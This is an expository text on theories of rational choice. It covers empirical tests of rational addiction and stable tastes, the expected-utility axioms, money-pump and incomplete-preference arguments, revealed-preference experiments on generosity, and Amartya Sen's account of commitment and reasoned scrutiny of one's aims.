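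Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), showed that the test on state data was fragile. It assumes that smokers can foresee next year's prices, yet legislatures had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend over time, the result changed sign. They then built a better test from the months between the passage of a cigarette tax and the day it took effect. American birth certificates record whether the mother smokes and how much, which gave them about four million observations a year from 1989. Smoking among these women fell after a tax had passed but before it took effect, which rules out complete myopia, at least in this group.

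Smoking less on learning of a coming tax does not show that a smoker follows a consistent plan. Someone who means to quit next month and then puts it off again may also cut down. Gruber and Köszegi built a model of such a smoker and could not distinguish it from Becker and Murphy's in their data. The two models imply different taxes. If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they are not, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves against their own earlier wishes, which raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. An economist can defend that increase without criticising anyone's ends, because the smoker's own preferences conflict over time.

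The usual test also finds rational addiction to goods that aren't addictive. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied it to annual Canadian data and found that milk, eggs and oranges appeared rationally addictive, milk even more so than cigarettes. The test checks whether consumption this year is correlated with consumption next year, after controlling for price and last year's consumption. But milk consumption changes slowly, so it is similar from one year to the next whether or not people plan ahead.

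In *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2021) reanalysed the same data with an equation that replaces next year's consumption with next year's price. Only cigarettes passed this version of the test. A higher price next year went with lower cigarette consumption this year (coefficient −0.14, standard error 0.015), while the coefficients for milk, eggs and oranges were not statistically significant. This is a clear improvement, but Gruber and Köszegi asked how consumers could know next year's prices, and that question applies here too. Their test with announced taxes remains more convincing evidence of foresight.

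Even the best of these results support only part of Stigler and Becker's proposal. They show that smokers look ahead, but people who look ahead could still have very different tastes, or tastes that change.

### How much tastes vary

The Global Preference Survey bears more directly on uniformity. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about their patience, attitude to risk, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours or punish unfairness. To measure patience, for instance, interviewers offered five imaginary choices between a sum today and a larger sum in a year, raising or lowering the later sum after each answer. The researchers chose most of the questions because the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

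People differed a great deal, mostly from others in their own country. Differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in patience, 9% of the variation in attitude to risk and 7% of the variation in willingness to punish. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since interviewers had only seven or eight minutes for the whole set of questions. But the answers also correlated with behaviour. Patient respondents saved more and had more education, and those willing to take risks were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. This counts against Stigler and Becker's claim that assuming differences in taste, which they called "a convenient crutch", had illuminated no significant behaviour.

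Stigler and Becker could reply that differences in measured patience reflect people's circumstances rather than their tastes. Someone who owes rent will take money today rather than a larger sum later, however much she cares about the future. Falk and colleagues scaled the sums to each country's median income and told people to assume no inflation, but respondents still differed in their debts and savings. The answers on altruism, for which interviewers asked how much of an unexpected €1,000 people would give to a good cause, are harder to explain by a hidden price.

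Evidence on stability over time is more favourable to the postulate. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation*, used a randomised programme that changed some participants' opportunities, and measured participants' risk attitudes, competitiveness and confidence more than once. Participants differed considerably from one another at any given time, but changes in their attitudes to risk and competition were consistent with preferences that depend on circumstances in a stable way, as Stigler and Becker's approach allows. Confidence seemed to depend on past experience.

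Another method estimates how much tastes must have changed to account for what people bought. Suppose cigarettes stay at $5 a pack while restaurant meals rise from $10 to $12. In the first year a man spends $100 on ten packs and five meals, though four packs and eight meals would have cost the same. In the second year he buys the four packs and eight meals for $116, though his old basket would have cost $110. No fixed ranking in which more is better fits both choices. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues developed a way to calculate the smallest change in tastes that would reconcile such choices, and applied it to tobacco in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. They found statistically significant differences between education groups in how much people would pay for a little more tobacco.

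### Whether anything could refute the postulate

Stigler and Becker could accept all of this and say that the man in the example had learned about lung cancer. On their account, he had always wanted health and discovered that smoking harmed it more than he had thought. This may well be true, but they could give an explanation of this kind whatever he did.

Suppose Anna gets 2√t units of utility from t hours of music and Ben gets √t, and that they are alike in every other respect. One economist says that Anna likes music twice as much. Another says that both like music appreciation equally, but that Anna produces 2√t units of it in t hours and Ben only √t. Both descriptions predict the same choices at every wage and price, so Anna's and Ben's choices cannot show which is correct. An economist can also say that someone who stops wanting what she cannot have has kept the same tastes and only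 lost the skill of enjoying it. Elster thought a theory of rationality should question this kind of change.

The second description adds to the first only if the economist also specifies where skill comes from. If she claims that it depends only on schooling and past listening, then Ben should come to choose as Anna does once he has had the same lessons and heard as many concerts. If he does not, her claim is wrong. She can still save the postulate by supposing some further skill that nobody has measured, but this only renames the original difference in taste. Stigler and Becker objected to explanations by taste because tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", and unmeasured skills provide just as many.

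So although particular models built on the postulate can fail, the postulate itself probably can't. Stigler and Becker partly admitted this when they called their hypothesis trivial because it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as far as it will go. Becker and Murphy insisted that "more than language is involved", and they were right about their own theory, which predicts that smokers will respond to taxes before they take effect. As a rule for research, the postulate has been productive where economists could measure the prices and history that were supposed to explain behavior. It has done less to explain why people in similar circumstances differ. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation, from economists or anyone else, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

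Stigler and Becker's approach widens the scope for criticism that the thin theory already allows. If people want concert tickets, coats and cigarettes only as inputs to more basic commodities, then many apparent differences of taste are differences about means, and people can be wrong about means. A man who says that opera is not for him may have overestimated how long it would take to learn to enjoy it, and a friend can tell him so. But she cannot use the model to judge whether the commodities themselves are worth wanting. Social distinction is the clearest case, because on Stigler and Becker's account one person's gain in it is largely other people's loss. A universal desire for distinction would explain why people keep buying new coats, but it would not show that the desire is reasonable.

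## Expected-utility theory and rationality as coherent preference

A defender of the thin theory can answer that nobody needs to show that the desire for distinction is reasonable. A person can reject the standard a critic uses to call her ends unreasonable. But she can't dismiss the criticism that her preferences are incoherent as one more opinion about how to live, because it relies only on her own preferences.

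Expected-utility theory, which extends the thin theory to choices with uncertain results, strengthens this defence in two ways. First, under the theory's axioms, two apparently separate requirements, having consistent preferences and taking suitable means to one's ends, seem to be equivalent. Second, some philosophers argue that a person who violates the axioms can end up paying for what she could have had for nothing. If they are right, someone who satisfies the axioms makes no mistakes that she could recognise by her own standards, and any further criticism is a disagreement about what to want. This is the best case for treating coherence as the whole of rationality, though a decision theorist need not go so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theory as a "minimal account of rationality" that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which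 beliefs are reasonable.

### Preferences over lotteries

A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. Write px + (1 − p)z for a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences among lotteries must be like if she is to count as maximising expected utility. There are four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions that economists impose on any ranking, applied here to lotteries. The other two are new:

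- Continuity: if x ≽ y ≽ z, then there is a probability p at which she is indifferent between y and px + (1 − p)z.
- Independence: for any z and any p strictly between 0 and 1, x ≽ y exactly when px + (1 − p)z ≽ py + (1 − p)z.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Independence requires a person to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them.

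The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always weakly prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is calculated by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a town is about to receive vaccines for its children. In outcome A every child gets one, in B half of them do, and in C none do. Ruth wants the children to be well, so she ranks A first and C last. She is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then

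u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Victor wants the children to fall ill. He ranks C first and A last, and is indifferent between B and the same lottery. With u(C) = 1 and u(A) = 0, his utility for B is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Given a choice between B and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C, Ruth takes the lottery (0.8 against 0.7) and Victor takes B (0.3 against 0.2).

Ruth's case also shows why the theorem holds. She regards B as exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of A and otherwise C. Independence allows her to replace B with that lottery in an even chance of B or C, which leaves her with a 0.35 chance of A and otherwise C. She can reduce any lottery over the three outcomes to some chance of A in the same way, and she prefers the larger chance. If C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, that chance is the lottery's expected utility. These utilities are more informative than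 the numbers Jill wrote beside her list of foods, because the gap between C and B must be seven tenths of the gap between C and A. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so if C had utility 1 and A had utility 5, B would have 3.8.

If Ruth and Victor rank all other lotteries by these numbers, both satisfy every axiom. Reversing every preference in a set that satisfies the axioms produces another set that satisfies them. If u represents the first set, −u represents the second. So we can't use the axioms to distinguish a benevolent person from someone with exactly the opposite aims.

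Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of lotteries like these, in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, since L2 is certain, and L3 to L4, since they might win nothing either way. No utility function fits both preferences. If u($0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.34u($2,400) is greater than 0.33u($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller. The two pairs differ only in the last column, which is the same for both lotteries in each pair, so by the independence axiom it should not affect which lottery people prefer. Some defenders of these choices reply that winning nothing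 after passing up a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from winning nothing without having had that option.

The statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world. Walking without an umbrella, for example, is comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage's axioms include a counterpart of independence, called the sure-thing principle, and a condition that the size of the prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, they determine a single probability function for her beliefs as well as a utility function. But the axioms don't require her probabilities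 to fit the evidence, just as they don't rule out Victor's cruel aims.

### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. Philosophers have tried to provide one through money-pump arguments like the one about the stamp collector. Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

He begins with an academic whose dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs her only $500 each time. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Like the stamp collector, she pays $20 for each of three exchanges (A for C, C for B, and B for A) and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

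This works only if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows the dean will make these three offers and then stop. She can tell that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would eventually leave her with A at a total cost of $60. She would rather stop at C, having spent $20. So she pays once, for a contract she prefers to the one she had, and nobody has exploited her.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which he devised with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The dean first offers to let her keep A and leave if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer her a free exchange of A for B and, if she refuses that, a free exchange of A for C. She knows all this in advance and reasons backwards from the last offer.

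| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept |
| Second | B | C, since she would accept the third offer | Accept |
| First | A, less $20 | B, since she would accept the second offer | Accept |

She pays $20 for a contract she already had and could have kept by refusing three times. Nobody tricked her and she made no reasoning mistake, so Gustafsson concludes that her preferences are at fault.

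The argument assumes that she prefers A to B strongly enough to give up something she cares about, not necessarily money, to get A instead. It also assumes that she chooses at each stage by comparing only the options still open. A resolute person would instead decide at the outset to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Gustafsson answers that by the third offer she prefers C to A, all things considered, so refusing would go against her own preference. If she changed her preferences to make the plan easier to keep, she would be conceding that the original ones were defective.

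She might also object that she cares about not being exploited, so paying for A when she could have kept it for free is a worse outcome than just having A and $20 less. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about avoiding exploitation for its own sake. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. His defence of coherence therefore includes a substantive condition. It is also disputed whether the axioms would mean anything without such a condition.

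Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A, also violates transitivity, yet she has no reason to pay to exchange A for C. Gustafsson tries to solve this by making A slightly worse. If she still prefers the worse version of A to B, and now prefers C to it, she has a strict cycle. He recognises that this step may seem to assume part of what it is supposed to prove.

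The basic argument for independence is simpler. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. She holds the gamble on B or C, and a dealer offers to leave her alone for a dollar. If she refuses and wins B, he will offer to exchange it for A, and she would accept. Refusing therefore amounts to taking the gamble on A or C. She likes that gamble less than her present one minus a dollar, so she pays. Gustafsson's argument against Allais's preferences is a more elaborate version.

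Continuity is harder to defend. A person might refuse to accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get a second candy bar. Gustafsson can show only that an exploiter could get a fixed payment from someone who violates continuity while taking an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something up. He calls this almost a money-pump argument.

### Preferences with gaps

Some distinguished decision theorists have criticized completeness. The economist Robert Aumann, quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), thought all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of real life but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage among those who denied that rationality requires it. Defenders of completeness often answer that people do choose in the end. This settles the matter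 if a preference is only a disposition to choose, but if it is a judgment about which option is better, people can choose without having made one.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) explains how to tell indifference from a gap in someone's preferences, which makes them incomplete. Suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, her preferences have a gap.

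Gustafsson argues that a dealer can exploit such a person too. Suppose she owns the egg and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She exchanges the egg for the album.
4. She exchanges the egg for the album and pays $1.

At the fourth offer she might choose either the egg or the album less a dollar, since she has no preference between them. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it. At the second offer she would be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg less $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg less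 $1, which she gets by accepting. To be careful, she pays the dollar to keep an egg that she could have kept for nothing.

Thornley replies that she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She will not pay $1 for the album at the fourth offer if she has refused it for free, or pay $2 for the egg if she has refused to pay $1. She can therefore refuse the first offer safely and will end up with the egg or the album without paying for either. This rule never makes her act against a preference, because it applies only where she has none.

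Gustafsson had already considered a rule of this kind. He thinks the free album should not affect her choice after the fourth offer, because by then it is no longer available. That shows that she has no reason at that point to favour the egg, but she also has no reason to favour the album less a dollar, and the rule saves her from a loss. Thornley seems right that the threat of exploitation does not force anyone to have complete preferences.

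Thornley was writing for AI safety researchers, who often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else adopt a strategy that is worse by the agent's own standards. He shows that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage contain nothing about such strategies. They establish only which preferences a utility function can represent. Money-pump arguments concern such strategies, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions that people can reject.

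He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they fail if completeness fails. This is true of the arguments for the full axioms, but the narrower argument against the academic's cyclic preferences and the basic argument about the gamble on B or C do not assume completeness.

Another worry is that a person who follows Thornley's rule will gradually commit herself to a complete ranking, because each refusal rules out more options. Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this does not happen when the person knows what she may face, or at least the probabilities, and that it happens only to a limited extent when she is unaware of some possibilities.

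According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists take the moderate position that rational preferences may have gaps, as long as the gaps could be filled without violating the other requirements. Theorists often represent such preferences with several utility functions, so that a person prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Oddly, a person can then prefer a gamble to a sure option without preferring any of the gamble's possible outcomes to that option. Suppose a woman judges jobs by two such functions, which give the first job 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. She has no preference between any two of the jobs, but she prefers a coin toss between the first two to the third, because the toss has an expected score of 5 on each function. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when preferences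 are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, independence conflicts with the principle that excludes such cases, and proposes giving up independence.

### What the numbers measure

Suppose Ruth is indifferent between $250 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If her utilities are u($1,000) = 1 and u($0) = 0, then u($250) = 0.5. On one reading, the 0.5 only represents this indifference. On this reading, anyone who satisfies the axioms automatically maximises expected utility, so telling people to maximise it adds nothing to telling them to satisfy the axioms.

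On the other reading, utility is a real psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire. Ruth might then want $250 exactly a quarter as much as she wants $1,000 and also dislike risk. Her preferences would be coherent, although she would not be maximising the average strength of her satisfied desires, and the theorem gives no reason why she should. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation theorems and the foundations of decision theory*, argue that such theorems can neither establish what utilities and degrees of belief are nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

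The choice of reading affects whether coherence is the same thing as taking suitable means to one's ends. A man might long for the town's children to be well but be disposed to make every choice as Victor would. On the first reading, his utility function is Victor's and he pursues his ends perfectly. On the second, he defeats his own ends with every choice, yet violates no axiom. The best argument for coherence is therefore most secure when utility is only a representation, but then a person has no ends beyond what her ranking already contains.

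### Testing people for consistency

Economists can test for consistency without knowing what people want. If someone chooses x when she could have afforded y, she reveals a preference for x over y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of such preferences in which at least one is strict. When people choose from ordinary budgets, some well-behaved utility function fits all their choices if and only if those choices satisfy GARP.

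Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the test to generosity. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. Each task involved 40 to 100 tokens. A token was worth one to four points, often more to one person than to the other. Each point was worth 10 cents, and they carried out one randomly chosen decision for real money. Most students faced eight budgets, and those in the last of the five sessions faced eleven.

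In one task, a student had 40 tokens, each worth three points to her if she kept it or one point to the recipient if she passed it on. In another, she again had 40 tokens, but each was worth one point to her or three to the recipient. Suppose she passes on 32 tokens in the first task, which gives her 24 points and the recipient 32. In the second she passes on only eight, which gives her 32 points and the recipient 24. In each task, she could have chosen the division she picked in the other and had about five tokens left over. No stable ranking, generous or selfish, fits both choices.

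Economists measure how serious such a violation is by how much the budgets must shrink to remove it. Here they must shrink to about 87% of their size, so her efficiency score is 0.87. A related measure, the money pump index, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes, is the amount of money a trader could extract from the inconsistency, here about 13% of her spending.

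Andreoni and Miller found that only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the revealed-preference axioms they tested, and only three (1.7%) scored below 0.95. The test was hard to pass by chance. About 78% of simulated people who chose at random from the eight budgets failed it, as did 76% of simulated people whose choices the researchers drew from those real students had made on each budget.

The consistent students wanted very different things. Forty always kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same number of points, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. Most of the others fell between these patterns. When a token was worth the same to both people, students gave away 23% of the total on average. Generous choices can therefore pass the economist's test of rationality as easily as selfish ones.

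Some spiteful choices also pass the consistency test. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of the tokens and let 34 students each choose how much the tokens were worth. A student who had ten tokens when the recipient had 130 could lower the value for both, losing money to keep the recipient from getting so much more. Eight students reduced the value at least once, and four of them made choices that fitted a consistent set of preferences.

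In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a more demanding experiment, in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at widely varying prices. Each asset paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added to two thirds. Only 20 people (13%) were perfectly consistent with maximising a well-behaved utility function, and none were perfectly consistent with expected utility. Most efficiency scores were roughly between 0.8 and 0.9. These people's lower consistency does not mean that they were less rational than Andreoni and Miller's students, because more choices at more varied prices give people more chances to contradict themselves.

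Consistency also varied considerably between people, and part of the shortfall was systematic. Only 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for consistency with expected utility. When Dembo and colleagues allowed for people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones, the figure rose to 68.2%. Someone who avoids unknown odds can have a complete and transitive ranking of her options, so she need not be inconsistent in the way the academic with three contracts is. Calling her irrational assumes the sure-thing principle, and people who reject that principle can reasonably ask why coherence should require it.

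## Sen on commitment and reasoned scrutiny of one's aims

A utility function can fit a generous student's choices perfectly without showing whether giving her money away made her better off. In *Rational Fools*, Sen argued that economists overlook this because they use one preference ranking to describe what a person will choose, how well off she will be, and often what she thinks ought to be done.

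The option that would make a person happiest, the one she thinks she ought to take, and the one she chooses can all differ. Nadia's brother is ill, and she can keep working as before, pay for a carer, or move in with him. She would be happiest if she kept working, and she thinks she ought to move in, but she will pay for a carer.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her welfare | Keep working | Pay for a carer | Move in |
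| What she thinks she ought to do | Move in | Pay for a carer | Keep working |
| What she would choose | Pay for a carer | Keep working | Move in |

Each row is complete and transitive, so consistency gives no reason to treat any one of them as "her" ranking. Sen thought that a person who had no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool, however consistent his choices. He described such a person as "decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering".

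### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others can affect what people do. In sympathy, other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare, as when hearing about torture makes someone ill. In commitment, a person acts for a reason other than her own welfare, even if acting reduces it. Someone who is no worse off for hearing about torture, but thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, shows commitment.

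Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. Sen thought A's anger suggested that he would not have taken the small apple out of sympathy. If B's pleasure in the large apple were enough to please A, A would have lost nothing. A probably wanted the large apple and would have left it only because he thought that was right.

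The philosopher and economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows commitment, as Peacock explains. A may have given his answer only because it made him look good. Even if he was honest, he may be angry about B's manners more than about the apple. *Sen's Apples* uses the story to explain one kind of commitment, following a social norm to one's own disadvantage. On that reading, we would expect A to be angry about B's manners, because A follows the norm and B broke it.

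For Sen, a committed act can be the one that is best for the person, as long as she would have done it even if it were not. A campaigner who enjoys protest marches is committed if she would also have marched in the rain. Peacock therefore distinguishes sympathy from commitment by the person's reason for acting, not by the welfare she expects.

Sen thought that everyday life depends on commitment. To illustrate this, he imagined a stranger asking a purely self-interested man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter for him on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check for anything valuable. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, lists other cases in which Sen found commitment, including voting, contributing to public goods and working hard when nobody is checking. Commitment can also serve bad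 causes. People may make sacrifices for a group when they would do better to question what the group stands for.

This matters to economists because they often infer from a person's choice that it made her better off. Suppose two women each give $100 to a campaign against torture. The first has been losing sleep over the victims, and she presumably values her relief at $100 or more. The second sleeps soundly and gives because she thinks she should. She may just be $100 poorer, in which case an economist who counts her gift as evidence of a benefit to her is wrong. A complete record of the women's donations would not show this difference, and Sen concluded that economists also need evidence from introspection and discussion.

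### Whose preferences and whose goals

In later work Sen divided the assumption of self-interest into three. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, describes them as follows:

- Self-centred welfare: nothing affects how well off a person is except what she consumes and how her own life goes in other ways.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
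- Self-goal choice: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals.

The woman who loses sleep over torture violates only the first assumption, which Osmani says Becker also gave up when he brought altruism into economics. Someone who wants a river to be clean long after her death violates the second, because she has a goal other than her own welfare. A person violates the third only if she acts on something other than her own goals, however unselfish those goals are. Sen thought that people sometimes do this and that it can be rational.

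Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) introduced an exchange on these claims. Sen had called commitment "counterpreferential choice". Hausman, one of the contributors, agreed that people act from commitment but denied that they act against their preferences in doing so. He takes a preference to be an all-things-considered ranking, which already reflects every reason the person gives weight to. On this usage, if A would leave the large apple out of politeness, then he prefers to have the small one, taking manners into account. Economists can keep their models of choice, as long as they stop assuming that people always prefer what is best for themselves.

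Sen could accept most of this, because he had attacked that assumption himself. His remaining complaint is that an all-things-considered ranking doesn't show which considerations went into it, and that these can affect what people do next. If the two donors could take a pill that stopped them feeling distress, the first might take it and keep her $100, while the second would still give. An economist who knew only that both prefer giving to not giving could not have predicted this difference. Hausman could reply that the economist should find out why people have their preferences, and he and Sen agree on that. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "preference".

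The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a deeper difficulty in *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005). On the usual account of agency, to act is to pursue a goal in light of one's beliefs. Commitment can change a person's goals, as when someone comes to care about a river. But Sen seemed to say that people can act on commitments that displace their own goals, and it is hard to see how. Cudd puts the problem as a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside the person, the action doesn't seem to be an exercise of her own agency, but if it comes from within, it looks like another of her goals.

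Pettit's solution is to read Sen as using "goal" narrowly, for the standing aims that form an integrated system in a person's life. Someone who acts from commitment forms a new goal that puts another person's good first, perhaps just for that occasion.

In his own contribution, *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen keeps the stronger claim. He holds that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, and that living in a society gives them reasons to consider other people's goals too. He gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). An airline passenger is enjoying the sunshine in a window seat when the man beside her asks her to lower the shade so that he can play a computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read a newspaper, but she lowers the shade. Sen says she has let the man pursue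 his goal without making it her own.

Pettit can answer that the passenger did acquire a goal, either to lower the shade or to be considerate. In that sense everyone who acts on purpose acts on her own goal, so self-goal choice rules out no purposeful action. But sharing her neighbour's goal is different from letting him pursue it. If the passenger shared it, she would be pleased if he won, and might offer him her charger when his battery ran low. If she was only letting him pursue it, she would do neither. Sen is right that a theory of behaviour needs this distinction, though Pettit is also right that the passenger is still pursuing a purpose of her own. They still disagree about whether following a rule is a way of pursuing a goal or a limit on how one pursues it.

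Cudd's own solution is that some commitments are tacit, meaning that they regulate what a person does without her being conscious of them. Someone who gives a stranger correct directions usually does so without considering lying or adopting honesty as an aim for the occasion. This plausibly describes many everyday cases, but it fits less well when someone keeps a promise knowing exactly what she will lose by it.

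### Rankings of rankings

Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a ranking of rankings, which he called a meta-ranking. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She prefers the lamb to the vegetables but would rather have the opposite preference, and she may order the vegetables for that reason.

Nadia can do the same with the three rankings in the table. She thinks it would be best to act on the second row, next best to act on the third, and worst to act on the first. If W, O and C stand for the rankings by welfare, by what she ought to do and by what she would choose, her meta-ranking is

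O ≻ C ≻ W

The meta-ranking contains more information than O. O alone shows that Nadia thinks she should move in with her brother, but not whether she sees any merit in the way she actually chooses. The meta-ranking shows that she thinks her actual way of choosing is better than pure self-interest. It does not determine what she will do, since she can rank O highest and still fail to act on it.

Sen also used meta-rankings to explain why people cooperate when it seems to be against their interests. For example, two neighbours might share a staircase that takes three hours of work to clean. Each cleaning is worth two hours to each of them, and if both clean, the benefits add up.

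| | The other cleans | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| She cleans | 1 | −1 |
| She does not | 2 | 0 |

The numbers are the hours she gains, and her neighbour faces the same choice. Each gains an hour more by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so if both look only to their own gain, neither cleans and both gain nothing. If each acted as if she preferred to clean whenever the other did, and trusted the other to clean, both would gain an hour and be better off even by their actual preferences.

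This is the prisoner's dilemma, and experimenters have often found that people cooperate in it. Sen suggested that these people understand the game. They may have asked what preferences they would like the other player to have, then considered having those preferences themselves or acting as if they did. Self-interest alone does not support the last step, because each neighbour would gain most if only the other took it. She needs a further reason not to make an exception of herself. Sen described this reasoning as somewhat Kantian, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

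### Reasoned scrutiny

In 1977 Sen saw little merit in debating the proper definition of rationality, and said that none of his criticisms depended on how it was defined. A defender of the thin theory could accept them all, because she need not assume that people are selfish or that their choices make them better off. She can count commitments among the preferences that a rational person satisfies, and can even include a preference for having different preferences.

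In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen defined rationality as the discipline of subjecting one's choices to reasoned scrutiny, including choices of objectives, values and priorities as well as actions. A defender of thin rationality cannot easily accept this definition. Consistency and the pursuit of one's aims still matter on this view, but a person can satisfy both requirements and be irrational because she has never examined her aims.

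Sen's example is a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. As The New York Review of Books explains, if the man wants to be rid of his toes, he is acting consistently and in line with his goal. An economist who looks only for consistency cannot criticise him, except perhaps by suggesting that a sharper knife would be faster. Pauer-Studer (2007), in *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason*, takes Sen to mean that maximising is necessary but not sufficient for rationality, and that pursuing a crazy aim efficiently is "patently stupid".

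The thin theory allows more criticism here than the example suggests. The man probably also wants to walk without pain, so a critic can point out that his aims conflict, just as she could with Peter and his mouse droppings. The example counts against the thin theory only if his injuries would frustrate none of his other desires. In that case the theory gives no grounds for criticism, while Sen can still ask him why he wants to lose his toes and whether the answer satisfies him.

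Sen's test excludes aims that a person would abandon if she thought about them. It can also expose imprudence, as when someone has never asked whether a passing wish is worth its later consequences. She need not deliberate before every act, since Sen says in *The Idea of Justice* that the reasoning behind a choice may be implicit, provided she could sustain it on reflection. His standard goes further than Robbins's. Robbins thought voters who favour a tariff choose rationally if they know what they are giving up for it. Sen would also ask them whether the countryside they want to protect matters as much as they suppose, and why.

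People who examine their aims in this way will not all arrive at the same ones, because they start from different values and commitments, and Sen gives no list of approved ends to check these against. Osmani points out that someone might scrutinise her life carefully and still decide to pursue only her own interest. Sen objects to economists who assume this conclusion in advance, not to everyone who reaches it.

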